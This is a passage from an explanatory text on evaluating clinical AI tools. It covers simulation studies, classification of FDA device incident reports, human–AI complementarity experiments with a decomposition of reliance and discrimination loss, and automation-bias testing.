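Someone observing real work may wait weeks for an unusual situation to arise, and has to step in if a patient is in danger. A clinical simulation avoids both problems, and a hospital can run one before the system goes live. Borycki and colleagues define clinical simulation as observing representative users while they carry out realistic, complex tasks in a real-world setting.

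Kushniruk, Triola and colleagues (2005), in *Technology induced error and usability*, used a simpler set-up than a full simulation. They made video and audio recordings of ten physicians thinking aloud while entering prescriptions from a medication list into a program on a handheld device. They then coded the recordings for usability problems, most of which came from the design of the interface, and identified the errors in the prescriptions. Certain kinds of usability problem were closely associated with particular kinds of error. People often struggle with an interface many times before it causes a serious error, so a designer who knows which struggles lead to errors can fix those first. However, the task tested only data entry and could not have revealed the stock-size mechanism, because the list already told the physicians what to prescribe.

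A fuller simulation, along the lines that Borycki and colleagues describe, goes roughly as follows:

1. Recruit 10 to 20 people from the group that will use the system.
2. Write scenarios that include routine, urgent and unusual cases, and some situations that have led to errors elsewhere. For an ordering system, one scenario could call for an unfamiliar drug that the pharmacy stocks only in small units. Decide in advance what would count as a correct result.
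3. Reproduce the setting as well as the software. If people normally work with paper charts, interruptions and a colleague on the phone, the simulation needs them too.
4. Record the screen, the room and the participants' voices, so that an analyst can line them up afterwards.
5. Ask participants to say what they are thinking as they work.
6. Transcribe the speech, add what each person did on screen, and code the result for usability problems and for errors. Then check which problems came just before which errors.

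The separate recordings matter because each can mislead when taken alone. Suppose a doctor chooses "every eight hours" for a drug, and the form resets itself to "every six hours" when she picks the strength. She says "that looks fine" and submits the order. From the audio, an analyst would think that she had ordered what she intended. From the finished order, the same analyst might think that she had chosen the wrong interval. Only the screen recording shows the form changing her entry. (If the form's specification forbids this, the reset is a component failure, and the simulation has found that as well.)

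It is sensible to have different people code the usability problems and the errors, because someone who already knows that an order was wrong will tend to find a usability problem close by. Coders also need to agree on their terms, or two teams could code the same recording correctly and produce tables that seem to disagree. For example, Borycki and colleagues use "slip" for a near miss and "mistake" for an error that goes through, whereas Redwood and colleagues follow the more usual psychological meanings, in which a slip is a failure of attention and a mistake is a failure of reasoning or planning.

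Simulations with few participants usually reveal common problems but miss rare ones. If a design flaw affects one user in ten, a simulation with 10 people has about a 65% chance of showing it, and one with 20 people about 88%. For a flaw that affects one user in a hundred, the chances are only about 10% and 18%. Finding no errors is therefore weak evidence that rare ones are absent, unless the scenarios are designed to create the conditions in which they occur.

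Thinking aloud may also slow people down or make them more careful than they would be on a busy ward. For urgent scenarios, it may be better to let participants work normally and then talk through the recording with them.

Expert inspection is cheaper than simulation, but with Borycki and colleagues' 38 safety rules (or heuristics) it covered workflow poorly. A panel of three experts derived the rules from the ten articles, out of 213, that met the selection criteria. Fourteen rules concern the system's content, ten workflow, eight safeguards and six functions. An analyst inspecting an electronic patient record could apply six of the 14 content rules but only two of the ten on workflow. One of the workflow rules is that a system should accommodate clinicians' physical activities, which is hard to judge from a desk. Inspection worked best for fixed features of the screen, such as whether it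 clearly displays when someone last updated a medication. In 2013 it was still unknown whether the rules could predict the errors that real users make, since the simulations meant to test this were the next stage of the work.

### Using these methods for clinical AI

Researchers now recommend much of this approach for clinical AI. In their 2025 review, Borycki and colleagues advise testing AI tools in stages, from the laboratory to the settings where people will use them. The common gaps they list include failures to test a tool in a new environment, under rare conditions, for usability, or for how it fits into the workflow. In *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics* (2025), Kushniruk and Kaufman reviewed research from 2022 and 2023 and found a rapid increase in studies of how people use AI in health care. They also describe a general move from laboratory tests towards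 testing systems in place, and note that large studies of automatically collected usage data complement small, detailed ones. Both papers are reviews, so they are better evidence of what researchers recommend and study than of how many errors these methods catch in AI tools.

Simulations need some adjustment for a language model, because it may give each participant a different answer. An investigator can save one answer and show it to everyone, which isolates the effects of the user and the interface. The investigator can also run the model live and save every exchange, which is closer to actual use but makes the participants harder to compare. For a chatbot, participants should also describe the problem in their own words, since a scripted question would hide anything they might have left out. If the developer updates the model, the results may no longer apply.

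Automatic usage data lets researchers study far more people than they could shadow, but it has the same limitation as the order logs in Philadelphia. Suppose a hospital's AI tool detects that a patient is getting worse and posts an alert on a dashboard, but the nurses work from handheld devices and seldom look at it. The log will show a correct alert delivered on time, while someone who spends a shift on the ward will see that nobody read it.

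## Classifying incident reports

An investigator who arrives after the event can't watch the device being used, and usually starts from a written report that may be only a few sentences long. Sorting many such reports into device problems and use problems shows roughly where errors occur most. It rarely shows why a particular event happened, partly because neither label fits an error that arose from the interaction between the person and the device.

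### Sorting 266 reports

In the United States, reports about medical devices go into the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. The FDA planned to move MAUDE into a new combined system in May 2026.

The heart monitor case comes from a review, summarised by Macquarie University, of MAUDE reports from January 2015 to October 2021. The researchers started with 508 devices that earlier publications had described as using AI. They searched the database for each one and kept a report only if the maker's marketing or approval documents confirmed that the device used machine learning. That left 266 events involving 25 devices.

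Two researchers read each report independently. They classified its consequences, from a mere complaint up to harm, and then its cause. They first classified the cause as a device problem or a use problem, and then picked a narrower category. They assigned each event only one cause, either the root cause the reporter had named or the most significant factor leading to the event. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third colleague if necessary.

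| Where the problem arose | Type | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting data into the device | Device | 218 | A mammography machine stops partway through a scan |
| Processing inside the device | Device | 28 | Software measures the urine in a bladder inaccurately |
| Output from the device | Device | 1 | The program freezes while someone is viewing images |
| The user's input or settings | Use | 11 | A user calibrates a patient's position wrongly before radiotherapy |
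| Use against the device's instructions or purpose | Use | 7 | Someone having a heart attack consults a monitor that cannot detect one |

Device problems made up 248 of the events (93%) and use problems 18 (7%). The paper's counts for the separate stages add up to one fewer than its total.

The 93% overstates how often the AI was at fault. In 203 events the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical failures such as a broken part or a machine that would not start. Errors in the algorithm's processing were the main contributor in only 25 events, about 9%. The count of one event under "output" is also misleading, because the researchers put the five heart monitor cases under "use", as the maker had, although the wording on the display arguably contributed to them.

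### Testing the harm figure

Harm followed 10 of the 18 use problems and 33 of the 248 device problems. The relative risk is the ratio of those two proportions:

- use problems: 10 ÷ 18 = 0.556, or 56%
- device problems: 33 ÷ 248 = 0.133, or 13%
- relative risk: 0.556 ÷ 0.133 = 4.2

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the coding, and with only 18 use problems, a few coding decisions can change the ratio considerably. If the coders had classed three of the ten harmful use problems as device problems, the ratio would have been 3.3.

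One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Among the other 82, use problems make up about a fifth instead of 7% (17 or 18 events, depending on how the researchers coded a biopsy for which someone had entered the wrong data). The 93% figure therefore mostly reflects mechanical problems with one product. The harm ratio does not depend on that product and is still between 4.3 and 5.1 when its reports are excluded.

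The reporting rules are a bigger problem for the relative risk. Under FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It need not report an event that it attributes solely to user error if nobody died or was seriously injured. The database therefore includes harmless malfunctions but omits many harmless use errors, which raises the proportion of reported use problems that involve harm.

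Relatively few missing reports could explain the whole difference. If 57 harmless mistakes went unreported across 25 devices in nearly seven years, the true figure would be ten harmful cases among 75 use problems, or 13%, the same as for device problems. Nobody knows the real number, but 57 seems low for devices in everyday use. Counting unreported harmless malfunctions, however, would widen the difference.

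The review's definition of harm probably understates the role of use problems. Of the 43 harmful events, 23 were additional exposures to X-rays, typically because a scan failed and staff had to repeat it. The review gave each of these the same weight as a death. Most of them look like equipment faults, so a stricter definition that excluded them would have made the ratio larger.

The figure is a good reason to read reports of use problems carefully, since more than half of them involved harm, but it does not establish that a use error is four times as dangerous as a malfunction. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to estimate how often events happen or to compare devices. Many events go unreported, and the database lacks information on how often people use each device.

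According to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about a surgical navigation system in roughly its first three years on the market. After the maker added AI, the agency received at least 100. The AI may have caused the increase, but surgeons may also have used the system in more operations or become more willing to report problems.

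### The rule of one cause

The rule that each event has a single cause is the most damaging limit for interaction errors. In one of the 266 reports, a user was planning radiotherapy from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, on a laptop with a small screen. The user apparently clicked on a function by accident and moved the target area. Whoever reviewed and approved the plan missed the change, and the first treatment was delivered to the wrong place. The event is classified as a user input error. A coder could equally have attributed it to the interface, which let a stray click move the target, or to the review, which was meant to catch such mistakes.

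Makers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, so the stated root cause was usually the maker's opinion. Several makers wrote that the device had worked as designed and that the event was therefore the user's error. In two reports, however, a maker of radiotherapy planning software added that it would consider usability improvements to prevent similar errors, in effect admitting that poor usability was also a cause.

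Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) describes 16 more recent reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to detect abnormal rhythms. Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one event, and attributed some of the reports to user confusion and some to problems with displaying data. Under the rule that each report is assigned one cause, a report of a user confused by a display has to be classified as either user confusion or a display problem.

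### Use problems and recalls

Recalls are a different kind of evidence, because someone has decided that the product needs correcting or withdrawing. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which were later recalled. They collected problem codes for each device from MAUDE and from safety notices in 18 European countries. One code covers usage problems, in which people did not use the device as its maker expected.

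Of the 31 devices with a usage code, 12 had a recall (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjustment for the devices' other characteristics and problems, the hazard of recall (the rate of recall among devices that have not yet had one) was 3.33 times as high for devices with a usage code. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with both no association and a very strong one.

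The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that use-related deviations most often triggered recalls. The data cannot show this, because each code describes a device, not a recall. A device could have a usage report one year and a recall for faulty software the next. The codes also record only whether anyone had reported such a problem by August 2024, so some of the reports may have come after the recall. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had a usage code, only slightly more than the 11 with a software code and the 10 with an output code, and a device could have several codes.

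Much of the gap between 39% and 3.6% probably reflects whether a device had any reports. Only 77 of the 903 devices appeared in either source. Of those 77, 46 had no usage code, and 9 of the 46 (about 20%) had a recall. That 20% is a fairer comparison for the 39%, which is about twice as high.

A study that counted the causes of the recalls themselves had a different result. The study covered 950 AI devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recall events, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. A usage report therefore seems to be a warning sign that deserves follow-up, but weak evidence that the way people used a device led to its recall.

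### Labels that mislead

Each MAUDE report already has a label for the type of event. The main types are death, injury and malfunction, so none clearly fits a use error that hurt nobody. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, of which 275 involved one blood glucose meter. Its maker had filed 231 of the 275 as malfunctions, but according to the descriptions, the user caused many of these, for example by using an expired cartridge of test strips. Treating "malfunction" as "device problem" would therefore misclassify these events.

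The Macquarie researchers avoided that mistake by reading the descriptions. They also left out blood glucose meters because they found no evidence that the meters themselves used machine learning. Including a meter with this many user mistakes could have changed their 93% figure considerably, so the split depends on which products count as AI as well as on what went wrong with them.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who developed serious chest pain after a heart scan analysis came back negative. The maker filed the event as an injury, then found that an analyst had made a mistake and the software was not at fault. The Macquarie researchers classed a similar false negative from the same type of software as an algorithm error. They may well have been right, but such a label can change once someone traces how the analysis was done.

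Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to code 1,841 reports without showing it the manufacturers' codes. The model's event type differed from the manufacturer's in only 119 reports, but its code for the specific device problem often differed. Human reviewers then judged a sample of the disputed codes without knowing the source of each. When they had a preference, they chose the model's event type 88% of the time and its problem code 74%. Yet the reviewers agreed with one another on only 81% of event types and 76% of problem codes. Language models are now practical as second coders for thousands of reports, but they cannot supply facts that a report leaves out.

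Incident reports often lack the facts needed to classify them. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017), two pharmacists reviewed 2,522 medication-error reports from six sites and linked 1,308 of them to the ordering software. The reports varied so much in format and quality that the pharmacists could assign a cause to only 403 of the 1,308, or 31%. They could judge the software's role in all 1,308, concluding that it had actively contributed to 171 of the errors and that a better system might have prevented the other 1,137.

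That distinction helps with the rule of one cause, because one part of a system can start an error and another can fail to stop it. A workable procedure for sorting reports would be:

1. Read the description before looking at the reporter's label, and note who wrote it.
2. List every part that may have contributed: data capture, model, display, user and surrounding work.
3. For each part, record whether it helped cause the error or only failed to prevent it.
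4. Choose "cannot tell" when the report lacks the facts, even if that becomes the most common answer.
5. Have a second person code the same reports, and measure agreement before the two discuss them.

In the radiotherapy case, this would list the interface and the user as contributors and the review as a failed safeguard. There would then be more causes than events, which is awkward in a table but closer to what happened.

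### What a report needs

Before anyone can attribute an event, the report needs five things:

| Field | What to record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Everything the model received, including settings, documents and standing instructions | Whether the output was wrong for that input |
| Output as displayed | A saved copy of the screen, with any warnings and their position | Whether a correct result was easy to misread |
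| User's action | What the person did next, when, and what they took the output to mean | Whether the output affected what happened |
| Available checks | Who or what could have caught the error, and with what time and information | Whether a safeguard failed or never existed |
| Versions | The model, the interface and their configuration at that moment | Whether a rerun recreates the original conditions |

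The FDA's list of MAUDE fields includes the device's model number, problem codes and two narratives, but has no separate field for the exact input, the displayed output or the software version, so these details appear only if someone writes them down. The report texts that Li and colleagues analysed averaged about 120 words, and the shortest had four words. Existing fields are also often empty. In Babic and colleagues' sample of 943 reports, the location of the event was missing from all of them and the date of the event from 32%.

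The field for available checks is easy to neglect, but it can reverse a judgement. Li and colleagues quote a report about a 78-year-old stroke patient who could not understand what staff said to her. When she kept moving her head during an MRI scan, a technician went in to ask her to lie still and found that she had vomited and was not breathing. Staff could not revive her. The report adds that the head coil and the position of the surveillance camera had made it impossible to see her distress. Without that detail, a reader might blame the technicians for not noticing sooner.

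Software can save the input, the screen and the versions automatically when a user reports a problem. This matters most for online services, whose developers may change the model before an investigator examines it. The record should also include the configuration, given its role in the 695 incidents with AI agents. The reporter then has to write only what the software cannot record, such as what they were trying to do and how they understood the answer.

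A complete record often contains medical details or trade secrets, which the FDA removes from reports before publishing them. An organisation that wants to work out what caused its incidents therefore needs to keep the full record itself, with restricted access, and publish a shorter version.

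## Comparing the person, the model and the two together

Incident reports leave out the many occasions when people used the same system without trouble. To measure how much people gain or lose by using a model, researchers run a large-scale substitution test, giving the same cases to people working alone, to the model alone, and to people working with the model. The results can show that people using the model miss answers it gets right on its own, but to learn how this happens, researchers have to look at the cases where the person and the model disagreed.

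### The basic experiment

The experiment scores people alone, the model alone, and people using the model on a set of cases with known answers, such as 100 X-rays for which later tests confirmed the diagnosis. If people using the model score highest, the pair has achieved complementary performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this synergy. They distinguish it from augmentation, which requires only that people do better with the model than without it.

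They describe an experiment that produced both results. Participants from the same pool used the same interface for different tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have gained 18 by copying its answer every time. On the birds, people were better than the AI, and people working with the AI did better than either alone.

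People working without the model should still have whatever they would normally use, such as reference books. Otherwise, researchers will credit the model with help that any source could have given.

Tests of the model alone should use realistic prompts. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, gave 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice test to people, to two language models, and to people chatting with one of the models. The models' scores differed from those of the people using them by an average of 21 percentage points when the models had to reply with a single letter, but by 10 points when the models could answer freely. About half of the apparent effect of adding a person therefore came from the single-letter format.

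A model's score when tested alone is also a poor guide to how well people will do with it. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than the other model when both worked alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using the other model. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing a model alone and testing it with a person answer different questions, and that AI researchers often treat the first as the only one worth asking.

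Some tasks do not allow all three scores. The monitor in the heart monitor case cannot determine whether somebody should call an ambulance, so it has no score of its own. A researcher could still compare people who have the monitor with people who don't. If fewer people with the monitor called for help when they needed it, the monitor would be doing harm, however accurately it classified heart rhythms.

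### What a gap shows

Suppose people score 60% alone and 70% with a model that scores 85% by itself. The model has helped them, but they got 15 fewer answers right in every hundred than they would have by copying it. This shortfall comes from something about the way people use the model, so retraining it is not the obvious remedy.

The three scores do not show what goes wrong between the user and the model. Users may have seen the right answer and rejected it, or they may never have received it because they described the problem badly. Chang and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they kept the conversations. They examined more than 300 in which a user of GPT-4o submitted a wrong answer to a question that the model alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. The model gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer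 in 21%. Most of the users (69%) did not begin with the test's wording of the question, and many left out something essential.

Persuading these users to trust the model more could have helped about a third of them at most. The percentages are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. But an experiment that records only final scores would not show the distinction.

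The same caution applies to a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the physicians with GPT-4 were 2 points ahead, but the 95% confidence interval (−4 to 8) does not rule out a disadvantage. GPT-4 performed strongly when tested alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper presenting a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine. These results do not show that overconfident physicians ignored good advice. According to the review, the comparison with the model alone was exploratory, and the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause of any gap.

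A lower score than the model's does not always mean that the person should leave the decision to the model. An accuracy score normally counts every error equally, so a physician who accepts some extra false alarms to miss fewer cancers could score below the model and still serve patients better. If some errors matter more than others, the researcher should weight them more heavily before comparing the scores.

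### What the experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and most of the AI was not generative. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

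The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but trailed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They may be right, but part of the pattern follows from the fact that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who ignored the AI completely would lose nothing when they were better than the AI, and would fall short by the whole difference when the AI was better.

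The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the model alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero. Explaining the AI's answer or displaying its confidence made no significant difference.

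The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but only 54 of the 451 experiments had also tested the AI alone. In those 54, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 excluding eight outlying experiments. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this could reflect other features of those experiments.

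The agents may have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses are also slightly biased against the pair, because they compare it with the person or the model alone, whichever scored higher, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. That bias is probably too small to explain the whole deficit. A larger concern is that *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments must have used weaker models than those available now.

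Medical evidence is consistent with this but limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a form that could be combined, and the confidence interval for the combined risk ratio, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. In studies that scored the clinician, the model and the two together, the pair did not consistently outperform the model alone.

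In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians assessed five cases that called for decisions about treatment and care. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also found that physicians improved with AI. *AI Consilium*, which summarises both trials, notes that neither showed a clear advantage for physicians using AI over the AI alone.

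Complementary performance does occur, as with the birds. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock decisions with help from a conventional optimisation program, either by itself or together with a language model. With both, they scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, which were the person with the program and the language model with the program.

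Practice may help as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found better results in experiments that told participants whether they had been right, particularly when the AI also explained its answers. Experiments without such feedback may understate what experienced users could achieve.

A human-AI pair often performs worse than a strong model alone. An investigator who finds this result has reason to look for the cause, but the result is weak evidence that the particular interface is worse than others.

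### Dividing the loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI's advice from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in earlier research on reliance. If people do worse than the AI advising them, they seem to follow it too little, yet several experiments found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

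Their method compares users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right, given all the information in the case, and picks the one more likely to be right.

Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 cases with two possible answers, and anyone who reads the case details well enough can tell which answer is right. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong, so they disagree in 30 cases. In those 30, the person follows the AI 24 times and is right to do so in 17. The person keeps their own answer the other six times and is right to do so in three.

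| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | How often people adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their own | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Rational baseline | The score from always following whichever is better alone | 80 |
| Rational benchmark, R | The ideal decision-maker's score | 60 + 20 + 10 = 90 |
| Gain available, D | R minus the baseline | 10 |
| Observed score, B | What the users achieve | 60 + 17 + 3 = 80 |
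| Best score at the observed reliance level, Rm | The ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI as often as the users did | 60 + 20 + 6 = 86 |

For Rm, the ideal decision-maker must follow the AI in 24 disagreements, which include all 20 where the AI is right and four where the person is right. It can keep the person's correct answer in the remaining six.

The distance between R and B then divides into two losses, each expressed as a share of the gain available:

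- reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ D = (90 − 86) ÷ 10 = 0.4
- discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ D = (86 − 80) ÷ 10 = 0.6

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. These users follow the AI too often, since they should ideally follow it in 20 of the 30 disagreements. But lowering their trust alone could recover at most four of the ten lost cases.

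Even four is optimistic. If the users became more sceptical in general and dropped four of the 24 AI answers at random, they would on average lose about 2.8 right answers and avoid about 1.2 wrong ones, so their score would fall from 80 to about 78. To gain seven cases, they would have to reject exactly the seven wrong answers they had followed, and they lack the skill to identify them.

The three-way comparison would have shown none of this. It would report 70 for the person, 80 for the AI and 80 for the pair. Quite different users could produce the same three scores:

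| Users | Follow the AI | Rightly | Rightly keep their own answer | B | Rm | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the example | 24 times | 17 | 3 | 80 | 86 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| People who always follow the AI | 30 times | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| People who follow it only when sure | 10 times | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |

People who always follow the AI need to rely on it less. The cautious group needs to rely on it more, since they reject ten of its correct answers. The users in the example mainly need help telling its good answers from its bad ones. A warning that the AI can make mistakes might help people who always follow it, but it would probably make the cautious group perform worse.

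### The decomposition on real data

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three older experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The pairs achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no measurable improvement. Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, and the pairs gained only a small part of the possible improvement.

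An experiment by Lai and Tan also used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their answers. The experiment could hardly have shown complementary performance, however good the interface was. D is therefore worth calculating before blaming anyone for failing to achieve it.

A recent medical study published enough detail for a rough calculation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

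| First answers | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Neither right | 44 | 0 |
| All | 736 | 608 |

The AI alone got 644 of 736 answers right (87.5%), 36 more than the physicians got right in their final answers. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so the physicians' improvement might have come from a second look. But they corrected none of their 44 wrong answers on questions the AI also got wrong (the last row before the total). This suggests that a second look did little by itself, although these questions were probably harder.

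The definitions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lead to a simple test of such results. If people always keep an answer that they share with the AI, the pair beats the AI only when they rightly overrule it more often than they wrongly overrule it. In the 100-case example, users did each three times, so they tied with the AI. The physicians rightly overruled it 31 times and wrongly overruled it 61 times. They also abandoned six correct answers that they shared with the AI, so they ended up with 36 fewer correct answers than the AI alone.

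A better model makes this test harder to pass because it leaves fewer errors for people to correct. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found signs that people may correct an AI less when it has a large advantage over them, which they call a "dominance trap".

For the decomposition, the baseline is 644 and R is 692, the number of decisions in which at least one of the two was right. The gain available is 48. In the 219 disagreements where one side was right, the physicians followed the AI about 127 times (58%), while the ideal decision-maker would have followed it 171 times (78%). That makes Rm 648:

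- reliance loss = (692 − 648) ÷ 48 = 0.92
- discrimination loss = (648 − 608) ÷ 48 = 0.83

The two add up to more than 1 because the physicians scored below the baseline. The paper's title emphasises false reliance, and in 17 cases physicians gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. But on these figures, they also followed the AI too rarely overall, and this hurt their scores slightly more than following it in the wrong cases. General warnings about the AI's mistakes could easily have lowered their scores.

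The calculation is approximate because some of the 17 may have switched to a third answer, and the counts do not show how often the physician and the model disagreed when both were wrong. The calculation also pools all the physicians, whereas Guo and colleagues calculate Rm separately for each participant. Doing that here would shift some of the loss from discrimination to reliance.

The physicians' opinions of the cited sources may help explain the discrimination loss. Physicians were more likely to follow the AI's advice, right or wrong, when they judged that at least one source supported it. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time in these cases, compared with 34% otherwise, and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources experimentally, and the figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions.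 Investigators could test the explanation by keeping the AI's answers the same and changing how the interface presents the sources.

### Where the method stops working

The decomposition requires the answer a person would give before seeing the AI's. Most logs of real use don't contain it, because people often see the AI's answer first or turn to the AI before forming an opinion. Experimenters can ask for an answer in advance, but this may change how people then use the AI. Trials that vary whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer test this directly. Guo and colleagues suggest having participants complete all the cases alone and then repeat them with the AI.

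The benchmark also depends on how much the case details reveal. In the 100-case example, they revealed everything. If they revealed nothing, the ideal decision-maker could do no better than to follow the AI in every disagreement. R would then be 80, no gain would be available, and users who scored 80 would have lost nothing. Real cases fall between these two extremes.

When every case is different, as with written documents, researchers can't observe how often each side is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower limits on how well an ideal decision-maker could do. For the upper limit, they assume each case reveals its outcome, which makes the ideal decision-maker unrealistically good. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker use only each group's record. The physicians' figures above use the upper limit, so they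 probably overstate what a careful reader could have achieved.

Discrimination loss can have more than one cause. People may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or how likely they are to be right themselves. The display, their training or the time they had may be at fault. Trials with planted AI errors can measure more precisely how people respond to wrong advice, and interface substitution can show whether the display contributes.

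The method assumes that the AI gives one definite answer and that the person chooses between that answer and their own. Its largest gap is open conversation, where the AI's answer depends on what the person types, so there may be no fixed recommendation to accept or reject. The pair may also settle on something that neither would have proposed alone, a possibility that *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats as part of what complementarity means. Estimates of a quantity are similarly difficult, since people can choose a number between the AI's and their own.

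The three scores remain useful for a chatbot because they require only the final answers. To divide the loss by cause, the researcher also needs to check whether the right answer appeared in the conversation. If Chang and colleagues had applied the two-answer method to their chats, using GPT-4o's standalone answers as its advice, they would have counted all 300 or so of those failures as a user rejecting a correct answer, even though in nearly two thirds of them the user had never seen it.

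## Testing for automation bias

Researchers measure automation bias by planting mistakes in automated advice and counting how often people fail to catch them. They give wrong advice in some cases, withhold a needed warning in others, and give the same cases to people who have no aid. Acting on the wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the aid did not flag it is an error of omission. Planting mistakes also gives researchers more mistakes to study. Chanda and colleagues relied on the mistakes the AI happened to make, and had only 48 decisions in which the AI was wrong and the physician had been right.

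### The flight experiment

The original design comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Each student faced 100 of these events.

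Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them how to respond. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways but said the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could catch every error by checking the instruments.

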